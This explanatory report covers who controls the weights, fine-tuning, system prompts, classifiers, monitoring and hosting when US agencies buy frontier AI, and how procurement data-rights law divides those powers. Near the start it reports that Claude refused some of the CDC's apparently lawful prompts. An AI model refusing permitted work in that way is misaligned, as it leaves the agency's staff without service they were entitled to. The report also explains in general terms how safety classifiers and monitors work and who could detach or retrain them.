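# Who Controls Weights, Fine-Tuning and Safety Layers When Governments Buy Frontier AI Models

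## The parts of a frontier model and who can change each

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Governments use such models to summarise documents, write software and analyse intelligence, and mostly buy them from private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The buyer usually gets the use of a system whose parts several organisations own, run and adjust, and the contract only partly settles who may adjust each part.

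In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, ran into one of those questions. It was using the general commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The lawsuit behind that order arose when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a supply chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which allows the government to exclude it from them. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

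Suppose an agency asks a model for a lawful analysis and the model refuses. Who can change that, and by what right and technical means, depends on which part of the system produced the refusal and who controls that part.

### From developer to user

The developer trains the model. A cloud host runs it in data centres and delivers its answers over a network. An integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into a system it sells to the government, adds the software around it, for instance a search tool over the agency's own files. The agency pays for the result and its staff use it. In the plainest arrangement the chain looks like this:

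developer → cloud host → integrator → agency → individual user

A central purchasing body works alongside the chain, negotiating prices and terms for many agencies at once. In the United States this is the General Services Administration (GSA). In October 2026 it secured a 40% discount on Claude for federal agencies, with usage-based charges and no minimum purchase, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Agencies that order from GSA's schedule, a catalogue of pre-approved vendors, inherit the terms GSA negotiated and have little authority to modify them, as the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* An agency that objects to a restriction in those terms may have to rely on GSA to renegotiate it.

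Real chains are messier than the diagram. One company can occupy several places, as Google does when it serves its own model from its own cloud. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and it was those partners that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. The Pentagon also deals with developers directly. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. These were other transactions (OTs), which fall outside the ordinary procurement regulations and leave most of the terms to negotiation between the parties. Agencies sometimes also get a model they didn't ask for. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) how GSA bought software for tracking building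 maintenance that came with a chatbot, which the vendor had offered even though there was no stated requirement for one.

GSA has wavered over how far contract duties should depend on these roles. Its June 2026 draft of a clause for AI purchases sorted suppliers into developers, operators that host the model, integrators that configure it, and service providers that deliver the finished application, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause, effective from 19 October 2026, drops all four definitions, the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Its duties now apply to subcontractors only if they handle government data, Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A developer that supplies a model through another company and never handles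 the agency's data might therefore have few duties under the clause, even though its training decisions shape every answer.

### The parts of a deployed model

The central part of a frontier model is its weights, the numbers learned in training that make it behave as it does. To answer a prompt, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks one, appends it and repeats. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. The developer of a commercial frontier model normally keeps the exclusive right to alter its weights.

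The weights change only when somebody installs different ones. The District Court found it undisputed that deployed Claude models are static. One reason GAO gives for buying AI as a service is that AI systems, as federal law defines them, keep learning from new data. That is true of some systems, but not of a language model with fixed weights. Such a model still needs continued testing, because it can perform worse when the work it is used for changes.

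Developers first train a general model, called the base model, and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen data to change its skills or behaviour. Fine-tuning can change all the weights, or it can leave them as they are and produce an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only with the base model it was trained on. Many refusals come from fine-tuning in which the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests until it is likely to decline them. No setting turns off a refusal of this kind, so removing it requires training the model further or replacing it with another. An agency without access to the weights can do neither unless the developer offers a way.

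Some developers let customers supply data for fine-tuning but keep the weights on machines the customer cannot access. Others adapt the models themselves. Anthropic built its government models based on feedback from government customers, according to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. The first draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), used the term "Custom Development" for changes a supplier makes specifically for the government, including fine-tuned models.

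The system prompt is much easier to change. It is ordinary text that the application places before the user's input, with instructions such as "you are assisting trained epidemiologists". Whoever builds the application, usually the integrator and sometimes the agency, can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. If a model declines a question about a pathogen because it treats the user as a member of the public, a better system prompt may be enough to fix the problem. It is less likely to overcome a refusal that the developer has trained firmly into the weights.

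Classifiers are separate programs, often small models, that score prompts or answers for signs of forbidden content. Depending on how the operator has set them, they block the exchange or only flag it. Because they run outside the model, whoever runs the serving software can retune or remove them without changing the weights. A blocked answer and a trained refusal can look much the same to the user, so an agency may need the host's help to tell which one it has received. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards of this kind that can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt and cannot affect the model's behaviour.

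Logs are stored records of prompts and answers, and monitoring means checking them, by machine or by a person, for misuse or malfunction. The host decides what the system records, within the contract, and anyone who can open the records can see how the customer works. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores. The final GSA clause treats such records as sensitive for civilian agencies too. It defines "Government Usage Context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support inferences about its nonpublic activities.

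A safety layer is any technical safeguard on a deployed model, such as trained refusals, classifiers or monitoring. A usage policy is a set of contract terms that forbid certain uses, whether or not any technology enforces them. The District Court called the policy on the Pentagon's use of Claude "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The parties can change such a policy by signing new terms. Some government buyers want an "any lawful use" standard, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits, without further limits from the vendor.

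That standard would not by itself have helped the CDC, because permission to ask a question does not change the weights that produce the refusal. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon shows a similar gap between permission and technical control. It allows use for all lawful purposes, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety layers, including the classifiers. Tillipman, in Washington Technology, finds nothing in the language OpenAI has published that settles which provision prevails if a classifier blocks a lawful use.

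The last part is hosting, which consists of the machines and serving software that connect the other parts. An administrator with full control of the hosting can in principle detach a classifier, rewrite the system prompt, read the logs or load different weights, even if the contract forbids it. A party without this access cannot do any of these things itself, whatever its contract allows, and has to ask someone who can.

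### Ownership, licence and custody

Different parties often own a model's weights, hold a licence to use them and have custody of them, so the question "whose model is it?" can have more than one answer. The owner holds the intellectual property in the weights and decides who may use them. A licence is the owner's permission to use them within stated limits. Custody is physical and administrative control of the machines that store and run them.

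A developer can own a model's weights and still have no access to the deployed copies, as is the case with Claude Gov. Anthropic owns the model, and the Pentagon uses it under agreements that run partly through contractors. The deployed copies run on Pentagon systems, where Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" them. The evidence for this comes from Anthropic's own declarations, but the District Court noted that the government had not rebutted it.

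By contrast, OpenAI says it provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, where it continues to run and update the safeguards. The Pentagon has a licence, while OpenAI keeps ownership and at least much of the administrative control that custody involves.

Most federal buyers seem to be closer to the second position. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies and found that most of the contracts were for services, usually with a licence attached. This small sample was not chosen to be representative and included older kinds of AI, such as image recognition, so it gives only a rough idea of how agencies buy frontier models. GSA's June 2026 draft similarly let the contractor keep ownership of the base model and limited the government's licence to the purposes and scope of work in the contract.

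Having custody of a system without a sufficient licence can also limit what an agency can do with it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had a system that assessed disaster damage, but officials told GAO that they could not share its results with federal and state partners because the agency had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract. Data rights are the government's licence to use, change and share technical data and software it obtains under a contract.

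Owners have even less control over open-weight models. Developers publish the weights, so an agency can download a copy and take custody of it without asking anyone, subject to the model's licence. The final GSA clause distinguishes these from fully open models, whose developers also publish the architecture, code and training data.

### Six powers over a model

Control over a model consists of the powers to run, copy, change, inspect and replace it, and to switch it off. Each power requires both a right and a technical means, and a party may have one without the other.

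Running a model means getting answers from it, and nearly every purchase gives the buyer this power. Copying it means duplicating the weights onto another machine. Custody of the weights can make copying physically possible, though encryption may still prevent it and a licence may forbid it. The power to change a model consists of several powers, so an integrator may be free to rewrite the system prompt but have no access to the weights.

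Inspection also varies in depth. An agency can test a model from outside by giving it prompts and judging the answers. The Pentagon and its cloud providers do this with prompts that imitate real tasks before each new Claude model goes into operational use. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the evaluation. The final GSA clause reserves the government's right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness and safety. Such tests reveal the model's behaviour only on the prompts tried. Inspecting a model from inside requires access to its weights or training data, which vendors rarely give, and GSA's June draft expressly exempted contractors from disclosing model weights.

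Replacement matters more for models than for most equipment. Military buyers use "sustainment" to mean maintaining, repairing, upgrading and supporting a system after it enters service. The District Court found that nobody can patch Claude like conventional software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one entirely. On the Pentagon's systems, the new model must first pass the tests. Where the vendor runs the service, it may be able to switch models itself, and the customer then relies on the vendor to report the change. The final GSA clause gives contractors seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens a model's guardrails. Replacement can also mean moving to another company's model. If that costs so much that the buyer accepts terms it would otherwise refuse, the buyer is in vendor lock-in.

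An agency can always stop using a model, and the final GSA clause confirms the government's right to suspend use at any time. The vendor, however, may not be able to cut the agency off. Axios reports in *Anthropic* (2026) that the company told a federal appeals court it has no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon has deployed. On 12 June 2026, an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department effectively forced Anthropic to deactivate two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their public launch, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. Anthropic could comply because it still controlled access to those models. If its account to the court is right, it could not have deactivated a copy already running on the Pentagon's systems.

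## How US procurement law divides rights in purchased technology

When a US agency pays a company to develop software or equipment, the company usually keeps ownership of the software and designs, and the government receives a licence to use them. The scope of the licence depends mainly on who paid for the development and whether the product is commercial, though the parties can often negotiate different terms. These rules, written for things like aircraft parts and their drawings, now help determine whether an agency may copy an AI model, retrain it or give it to another contractor.

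The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs ordinary purchases across the executive branch, and a supplement, the DFARS, adds rules for the Pentagon. Both are being overhauled under an order President Trump issued in April 2025 to remove provisions that neither statute nor sound purchasing requires. Ahead of formal rulemaking, agencies have issued class deviations, which tell contracting officers, the officials who sign and administer contracts, to use new text in place of the codified regulation. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* that these deviations are the first of two phases, with public comment and final rules to follow. The first phase was still under way in the summer of 2026, when the Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) replaced a version dated 29 June.

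The Pentagon's current data-rights rules took effect on 1 February 2026 through its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*. Non-commercial technical data and software now share one subpart, 227.71, whereas the codified *Part 227* gave software its own subpart. At least one clause, on how contractors must treat information that carries another company's restrictive markings, has been renumbered from 252.227-7025 to 252.227-7994. Commentary still tends to cite the older clauses, 252.227-7013 for technical data and 252.227-7014 for software, and a contract signed before the change generally keeps its original clauses. Civilian agencies follow FAR subpart 27.4, which was kept but shortened, according to the Department of Labor's *Class Deviation for FAR Part 27*.

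### Who paid, and what the government gets

The Pentagon's rules separate technical data from computer software. Technical data is recorded scientific or technical information, such as drawings, test reports and software manuals. Computer software covers programs, source code, algorithms, formulae and related material that someone could use to recreate the software. For noncommercial items, the standard licence depends on who paid for development.

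| Who paid for development | Licence in technical data | Licence in software |
|---|---|---|
| The government alone | Unlimited rights | Unlimited rights |
| Both | Government purpose rights | Government purpose rights |
| The contractor alone | Limited rights | Restricted rights |

Unlimited rights let the government use, change and publish the material for any purpose, and allow others to do the same. Government purpose rights let it use and change the material internally without restriction, and share it outside the government for government purposes, which include competitive purchasing and sales to foreign governments. For example, it could give a program to a rival company bidding to maintain it, but the rival could not sell the program to its own customers. Under the older clauses, government purpose rights normally become unlimited rights after five years.

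The licences for privately funded work are much narrower. Limited rights keep technical data inside the government, with exceptions such as emergency repairs and certain support contractors. Restricted rights allow the government to run a program on one computer at a time, keep backup copies and modify it. A service contractor may work on the program to fix faults or combine it with other software, but may not reverse-engineer it for other purposes. These terms would hardly suit a frontier model, which runs on many processors and serves many users at once. Restricted rights forbid both unless the contract permits them.

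"Private expense" includes money from a contractor's indirect cost pools, the overheads it spreads across its business, even though the government may reimburse part of those overheads through the prices it pays. A contractor with a fixed-price contract cannot turn government-funded work into jointly funded work by overspending, because the rules ignore development costs above the contract price. Officials should determine the source of funding at the lowest practicable level, so a privately funded module can keep its own status inside a system otherwise paid for with public money.

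Some rights do not follow the table. By statute, the Pentagon gets unlimited rights in the data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, regardless of who paid for development, according to GAO's work on military data rights. Roland Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) notes that these rights do not usually extend to upgrades. Companies in the federal small-business research programmes get special protection for their data, normally for 20 years from the contract award. The parties can also agree a specially negotiated licence, for instance one that lets the government modify software at named sites without sharing it with the vendor's competitors.

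A licence is of little use if the contract doesn't require the company to deliver the data or software it covers. Under the 2026 rules, contracting officers are to list the data and software the contractor must deliver, price each item separately where practicable, and acquire only what the agency needs. This takes some judgement with a model, because an agency may learn only after a year of use that it needs to retrain the model, and by then it already depends on the supplier it is negotiating with.

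### Why commercial software comes on the vendor's licence

The funding test matters much less for commercial software. Software is commercial if it was developed or is regularly used for non-government purposes and has been licensed or offered to the public. Software also qualifies if it will reach the market in time for delivery or needs only minor modification for the contract. A model sold to businesses through a public service would normally qualify. A government version might too, but the definition does not specify how much change is still "minor".

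For commercial software, the codified DFARS tells agencies to accept the licence that the vendor customarily offers the public, unless it conflicts with federal procurement law or fails to meet the agency's needs. A typical conflict is a clause that makes the government cover all the vendor's legal losses, since federal officials generally cannot commit the government to an unlimited debt. The Pentagon switched to a revised FAR Part 12, which covers commercial buying, through its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*, also from 1 February 2026. Tillipman likewise wrote in Washington Technology the following month that a vendor of commercial AI need not grant the government broader rights than it grants other customers, and that an agency that wants more often has to pay for it.

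The rules let the vendor keep control of its product because it has already paid for development and expects to earn the money back from many customers, of which the government is only one. If selling to an agency meant giving up that control, many companies would not sell to the government. In 1994 Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, which pushed agencies towards ordinary commercial products and terms, and the current administration has pushed them further.

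Agencies get narrower and less uniform rights under commercial licences. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), Sean Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, observes that government purpose rights should in principle let every military service use a model that one of them has bought. A commercial licence, however, may confine the model to a particular programme, group of users or computing environment. Older contracts that define their deliverables in terms of one service's programme also leave it unclear whether other services may use the model, so lawyers may have to review each contract before a model can be moved. Courtney proposes a standard "Joint Deployment Rights" clause that would let all the services use, modify, test and redeploy a model, but acknowledges that it would probably reduce the number of willing vendors.

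### Buying routes and whose terms come first

An agency can buy the same model in several ways, and the choice largely determines whose terms the parties start from. Tillipman describes five in Washington Technology. In a direct commercial purchase under FAR Part 12, the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the default. The agency can ask for different terms, but the vendor has to agree.

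Agencies often acquire AI without a separate purchase, when a vendor offers it as an added feature under a large existing software agreement, as with Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini. The terms of that agreement then cover the AI, even if they were negotiated with email and spreadsheets in mind. To change them, the agency has to reopen the whole agreement, so the commercial terms usually stay. GAO warns that agencies that acquire AI this way, without terms written for it, run a greater risk of unexpected costs and of models that become less reliable over time.

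When an agency orders from the GSA Schedule, the terms GSA has negotiated take precedence, and in most cases only GSA and the vendor can change them. The Pentagon's 2026 data-rights text expressly excludes software bought through the Schedule, so a military office that orders a model this way cannot rely on subpart 227.71 to fill gaps in GSA's terms.

Agencies have the most room to bargain in a negotiated procurement under FAR Part 15. The agency writes the solicitation, the regulations supply standard clauses, and the two sides can negotiate data rights, transparency and usage before they sign. But the process is slow. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that contracts under the FAR can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer innovative. Tillipman finds that agencies tend to avoid Part 15 for AI because of this delay, and so they often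 give up their best chance to negotiate to get the model sooner.

Other transactions have no such default terms, so the parties can agree on broad government rights or strict vendor limits. This freedom can attract companies that worry about their intellectual property, but GAO has found that these agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency. The Pentagon's manual guiding staff on contractor data, updated in November 2025, covers other transactions as well as ordinary contracts, according to Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*.

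An agency that buys a model through an integrator has a contract with the integrator, which in turn has a commercial licence from the developer. Tillipman points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that rights and restrictions may then be spread over both contracts, so even a developer with its own government agreement cannot tell from that agreement how the military will use the model. The agency can renegotiate with the integrator, but the integrator cannot pass on rights it never received, and only the developer and the integrator can change their licence. The Pentagon's use of Claude through the data-analytics company Palantir has this structure, though Anthropic also has a direct agreement with the Pentagon.

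### Disputes, termination and the duty to keep working

If a developer with an ordinary contract believes that an agency is using its model in a way the contract forbids, it first submits a claim to the contracting officer under the Contract Disputes Act. The officer's decision is final unless the developer appeals in time, either to a board of contract appeals or to the US Court of Federal Claims. A developer that wins usually receives money, with interest. Tillipman stresses that a decision may come months or years after the use that caused the dispute.

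The developer normally has to keep working during a dispute. The statute allows agencies to require this, and paragraph (i) of the standard disputes clause, FAR 52.233-1, obliges the contractor to "proceed diligently" until the dispute is resolved. Few commercial contracts contain anything similar. Trope gives the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its work on the project. The contract is not public, but if it contained the usual clauses, Google could not have stopped work even while pursuing a claim that the Pentagon had broken its terms. Stopping early could also have hurt Google's record of past performance, which agencies consult when they choose contractors. Google later declined to seek follow-on contracts.

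Under the codified rules, the duty in the basic clause covers only disputes "arising under" the contract, meaning those that another clause of the contract can resolve. An alternate version extends the duty to disputes "relating to" the contract, which can include a claim that the government has breached it. A developer that objects to a forbidden use would therefore need to check which version it signed. A subcontractor generally has no contract with the government under which to bring a claim, so a developer whose model reaches an agency through an integrator usually needs the integrator to bring it.

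The government can terminate a contract for its own convenience, without showing that the contractor did anything wrong, and pay a settlement rather than damages for breach. The contractor has no matching right under the standard clauses. This gives an agency considerable leverage in a disagreement over licence terms, but termination would also harm the agency if it relies on the model and has no replacement.

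Other transactions may include none of these standard terms. Tillipman, citing the Pentagon's own guide, notes that the Contract Disputes Act does not apply to them. The parties can copy the usual procedures into the agreement but don't have to. If the agreement doesn't require the developer to keep performing during a dispute, no FAR clause does. The government likewise cannot count on the standard right to terminate for convenience. OpenAI says it could end its Pentagon agreement if the government broke the terms. Tillipman, in Washington Technology, cautions that the scope of that right depends on provisions OpenAI has not disclosed, such as how much notice it must give and whether the government gets time to fix the breach.

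Even a strong termination right does little about a use that has already happened. Federal law also lets a developer sue for compensation when the government uses its copyrighted work without permission, but not get an injunction to stop the use. Tillipman therefore thinks a developer's technical controls may achieve what its contract terms cannot, because a classifier can block a request before anyone acts on the answer.

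### The Pentagon's 2025 advice on AI rights

On 25 August 2025 the Pentagon published *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*, a guide for its acquisition staff. It supplements the *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025), which came out that April. Trope contrasts the April guidebook with guidance from 2001 that encouraged officials to acquire only the rights they absolutely needed. The change came from long experience with weapon programmes that could not maintain equipment because they lacked data.

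The guide's basic advice, as Trope quotes and analyses it, is to decide what a programme wants to do with an AI system over its life and then work out which rights that requires. Possible aims include:

- maintaining the system without depending on its contractor;
- retraining or tuning the model on new data;
- letting the government or another company modify the system;
- moving it to other platforms, or sharing it with allied forces;
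- extending it from a narrow first mission to broader ones.

The guide treats weights as part of "model data", along with the other parameters of a trained model. This data determines whether anyone can maintain and retrain the model or change its behaviour. A programme that expects to retrain a model or move it between platforms should therefore plan how to secure rights to the weights, the training data and the supporting documentation. The guide emphasises training data because a model's quality depends heavily on it. It also notes that buying AI as a service may complicate matters and require a better understanding of the government's short- and long-term needs.

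Another recommendation is that officials' strategy for dealing with vendors should explain which rights the government wants and why, and describe the data it requires, the intended uses and the licence it hopes for. A company that knows an agency wants to retrain a model on new equipment every year can price that right, or offer to do the retraining itself. If the agency simply asks for all the weights and rights, the company may well refuse to bid.

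Trope's main complaint is that the guide never specifies who will do the retraining. The guide mentions retraining nine times in fifteen pages, but "if the program will retrain models" could refer to retraining by the developer, the Pentagon or one of the developer's competitors. The difference matters greatly to a company that treats its weights as a trade secret. Trope also suspects that the phrase about modifying a model's behaviour reflects a wish to escape restrictions the developer has negotiated. The quoted passages do not establish that, because they list what weights make possible without claiming a right to do it. The guide also aims to protect privately developed technology and to weigh the cost of rights against their value. Still, a developer could reasonably ask what happens to the model's refusals when somebody else retrains it.

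The guide lists the use of commercially available technology among a programme's possible aims, alongside retraining and independence from the contractor. Commercial terms for frontier models usually keep the weights with the developer, so buying on those terms makes the other two aims harder to reach. The guide leaves negotiators to resolve this tension. It was published six weeks after the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, too late to help with them.

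### An adapted model, part by part

Suppose a developer trains a base model entirely with its own money and licenses it to the public. The Army then pays the developer, under an ordinary negotiated contract, to adapt the model to 200,000 maintenance reports to spot recurring engine faults. The developer trains an adapter and leaves the base weights unchanged.

The base weights are the easiest part to classify. The developer paid to develop them and sells access to the public, so if they count as software, they are commercial software, and the Army gets whatever rights the licence grants. The later Army contract does not change who paid for the original development. If the licence covers only answers from a hosted service, the Army has no right to a copy of the weights.

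The adapter probably falls at the other end of the table, under unlimited rights. Public money paid for all of it, and the Army can argue that the rule about the lowest practicable level allows it to be treated separately from the base model. If the adapter is non-commercial software, the Army has unlimited rights in it. The developer could reply that it is only a minor modification of a commercial product and belongs under the commercial licence. Unlimited rights would let the Army publish the adapter, but in either case it would need a licence for the base weights to run it.

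The sorting becomes harder if the developer fine-tunes all the weights. With an adapter, the privately funded original weights and the publicly funded changes sit in separate files. Full fine-tuning normally saves only their sum, although anyone who has the original weights can recover the changes by subtraction. The funding rules do not specify whether to look at the changes or the combined weights. If a court looked at the combined weights, it might treat the whole model as jointly funded and grant government purpose rights in all of it, including the part the developer paid for. A developer can reduce that risk by using an adapter and keeping careful records. Law360's *How Govt AI Protections May Affect Contractors Data Rights* gives similar advice about code, because the government typically gets unlimited rights in delivered software unless the contractor can show that it paid for the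 development. Under Pentagon contracts those rights may arise even without delivery, so a company needs to be able to trace which changes it made under which contract.

The Army owned the maintenance reports before the contract began, and supplying them for training does not give the developer ownership. The contract should settle whether the developer may keep the reports or use them to improve its commercial models. If the Army pays the developer to label each report with the type of fault, the labels are probably technical data made with public money, and the Army gets unlimited rights in them. Labels on personnel files might fall outside the Pentagon's categories, because technical data excludes administrative and financial information. The base model's training data remains the developer's, and parts of it may come from third parties whose licences forbid the developer to pass it on.

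Prompts and outputs also fit the law's categories poorly. Whether a mechanic's question and the model's answer count as technical data depends on their subject, and it is hard to say who "developed" an answer that a privately funded model produced from a government prompt. The safest course is for the contract to give the agency the right to keep, use and share prompts and outputs. A system prompt that the developer writes for the Army is close to the regulation's definition of a computer program, because it is a set of recorded instructions that makes a computer behave in a particular way. If the Army paid for the system prompt, it has a fair claim to unlimited rights in that prompt.

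Rights in the classifier, like rights in the adapter, depend largely on who paid to develop it. If the developer supplies the same classifier it gives all its customers, the commercial licence applies. If the Army pays for a new classifier that flags unsafe repair instructions, the Army probably gets unlimited rights in it and could take a copy to its next supplier. Paying for that classifier would not give the Army a right to switch off or replace classifiers on the developer's own servers.

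All of this assumes that weights are software, which is unsettled. According to a National Law Review article, the categories of software and technical data fit weights poorly and sometimes not at all. Weights may count as software because the model cannot be run or recreated without them. However, the regulation defines a program as a set of "instructions, rules, or routines", and weights are a very large table of numbers that such instructions use. The definition of software also excludes "computer data bases", a term missing from the subpart's list of definitions. If weights are not software, they would most naturally be technical data, since they are recorded technical information.

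The answer would hardly matter for the adapter, because full public funding gives the government unlimited rights in both columns. It could matter a lot for privately funded weights. If they were non-commercial software, restricted rights would let the government run them on only one computer at a time. If they were technical data, limited rights would let it run them anywhere inside the government, but outside contractors could see them only in a few cases.

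For commercial weights the difference might be larger still. The government gets the rights in commercial software that the licence grants, but the regulations give it certain rights in commercial technical data regardless of the licence. In *FlightSafety International Inc. v. Air Force* (2025), a federal appeals court decision about privately funded commercial data, Judge Dyk explains that the government's rights depend on the nature of the data as well as on who paid. An agency might argue that weights are data it needs to operate the system, and so fall under the statutory exception for operation and maintenance. Any developer would have good grounds to contest that argument, and would do so, since Congress wrote the exception with things like manuals in mind. The parties can avoid the question by naming the weights in the contract and stating what the government may do with them.

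Courtney proposes that contractors document the whole allocation of rights in an "AI bill of materials" that accompanies each model. It would record, among other things, which rights apply to each component and which third-party models are included. Some freely available models forbid commercial use, and a contractor might build one into a product without noticing the restriction. The record cannot settle questions the law leaves open, but it would show the next contracting officer what the parties thought they had agreed.

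### How agencies have handled rights in practice

Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed for its 2026 audit named data ownership and intellectual property as a challenge in buying AI. GAO also analysed 44 contracts and agreements from 13 selected acquisitions. These date from September 2018 to February 2025, so they show how agencies handled rights before the Pentagon's large frontier-model agreements, mostly when buying other kinds of AI.

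The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) lacked the rights to share its damage assessments, which its officials told GAO would be key to disaster recovery. The assessments were outputs, and a sentence or two in the original contract could have secured the right to share them. FEMA also had trouble with a generative AI tool that helped communities plan for natural hazards. To meet its deadlines, it used an existing contract, which limited the AI terms it could add, and it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. It has since retired both systems.

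Project Maven is a more encouraging case. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs Maven, held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff to decide which rights it needed to keep future competition open. Its officials reported writing more specific terms on data ownership and data rights into later contracts, though after the meeting they still wanted more training on rights clauses for AI contracts. Some officials with established AI programmes told GAO that the government should prioritise owning data over acquiring algorithms. That makes sense if models keep improving and agencies keep replacing them, since good data can help train or test the next model.

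Rights can also cost too much. Companies proposed licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI that would help the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle find targets. Across the fleet this came to more than $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army rejected the proposal and began looking for a cheaper form of licence. GSA avoided per-user licences for USAi, its platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models, and sought to pay by usage instead. It also wrote contract terms that specify who owns the data and limit vendors' access to users' chats.

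Each agency has largely had to work out these contract terms for itself. Officials told GAO they would welcome vetted terms to copy, and those at Veterans Affairs called their department's standard AI language outdated. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency management, had already told agencies in April 2025 to write ownership and intellectual property rights into AI contracts and to share useful clauses through a common repository. But none of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined required staff to collect lessons from those purchases, and officials at all four told GAO they were not prepared to contribute to the repository. GAO recommended that each agency require staff to collect these lessons, and all four agreed.

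## What weapon maintenance disputes showed about missing data rights

The military services argued with manufacturers over data rights long before they bought AI. A weapon system can stay in service for 40 years, and anyone who repairs it, makes its spare parts or builds more of it needs its drawings, specifications and procedures. If the government did not buy that data, or bought it without permission to share it, the original manufacturer is often the only company that can do the work.

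### Why programmes skip the data, and why it costs more later

A programme manager with a limited budget can spend it on more aircraft, better equipment or technical data. The benefit of the data may not appear until long after the manager has moved on. Rights to technical data may cost $1 billion, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (2011).

Pentagon policy also discouraged managers from buying data in the early 2000s. A January 2001 memo suggested that they might not need it under performance-based contracts, which pay a company to keep equipment working to an agreed standard. In May 2003 the Pentagon dropped its requirement that managers provide for long-term access to data. Such a contract can work well while the contractor performs at an acceptable price, but if the contractor stops doing so, the service needs the data to hire anyone else.

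Technical data usually costs more after the contract has been awarded. Suppose two companies are competing to build a vehicle and the Army asks each to include its technical data in the bid. A company that asks too much may lose the whole contract, so it offers the data for $50 million. Now suppose the Army leaves the data out of the contract and asks the winner for it five years later. Without the data, the Army expects to pay an extra $20 million a year for parts over the vehicle's remaining 30 years. The company can ask for almost $600 million, and the Army would still save a little by paying (ignoring interest). The company may also refuse to sell at any price, because the data would let competitors supply the parts.

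### The seven systems GAO studied in 2006

GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (July 2006) drew on interviews with officials responsible for 11 Army and Air Force systems. In seven of them, missing data rights had forced a service to change its plans for maintenance, production or spare parts. GAO found no such problem in three others and set aside the last, a mine-clearing vehicle that the Army had bought in an emergency.

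Three of the seven cases concerned major repairs to aircraft. Federal law requires the Pentagon to keep certain repair skills at government depots (large maintenance plants) and limits how much depot work it can give to contractors. The Air Force had bought the C-17 transport without the data its depots would need to repair it, because it did not expect them to do this work. A 2001 review concluded that they should. The prime contractor could not supply the data rights because it had never obtained them from its own suppliers. The supplier of the C-17's inertial navigation unit refused to provide repair data, which it considered proprietary.

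The Air Force chose not to buy some suppliers' data for the F-22 fighter in order to reduce the purchase price, then found that it needed depot repairs after all. By 2006 it had negotiated contracts for the data on four components, but officials worried that they might not get the rest.

The Air Force bought the C-130J transport as a commercial item, so it did not obtain the data its depots needed or the data it needed to buy parts unique to that model competitively. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2004 that buying the plane as a commercial item was unjustified. When the Air Force tried to buy the data in 2005, the manufacturer declined to sell. The Air Force then planned a separate partnership with each of about 90 suppliers, covering some 300 components, without knowing what the partnerships would cost to manage.

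In two other cases the Army wanted more of a product it already had. It had developed an armoured version of the Humvee in 1993, expecting to need only a few. As roadside bombs killed soldiers in Iraq, demand rose from 1,407 vehicles in August 2003 to 8,105 in September 2004. The manufacturer declined to sell the data, and the Army could not quickly bring in other suppliers. The M4 carbine shares 80% of its parts with the older M16 rifle, but its developer had paid for the other 20%, so the Army could not open M4 production to competition. The Army estimated that an M4 cost about twice as much as an M16, for which it had the rights. The weapons differ, so data rights may not explain the whole gap, but the M16's price had fallen significantly after competition.

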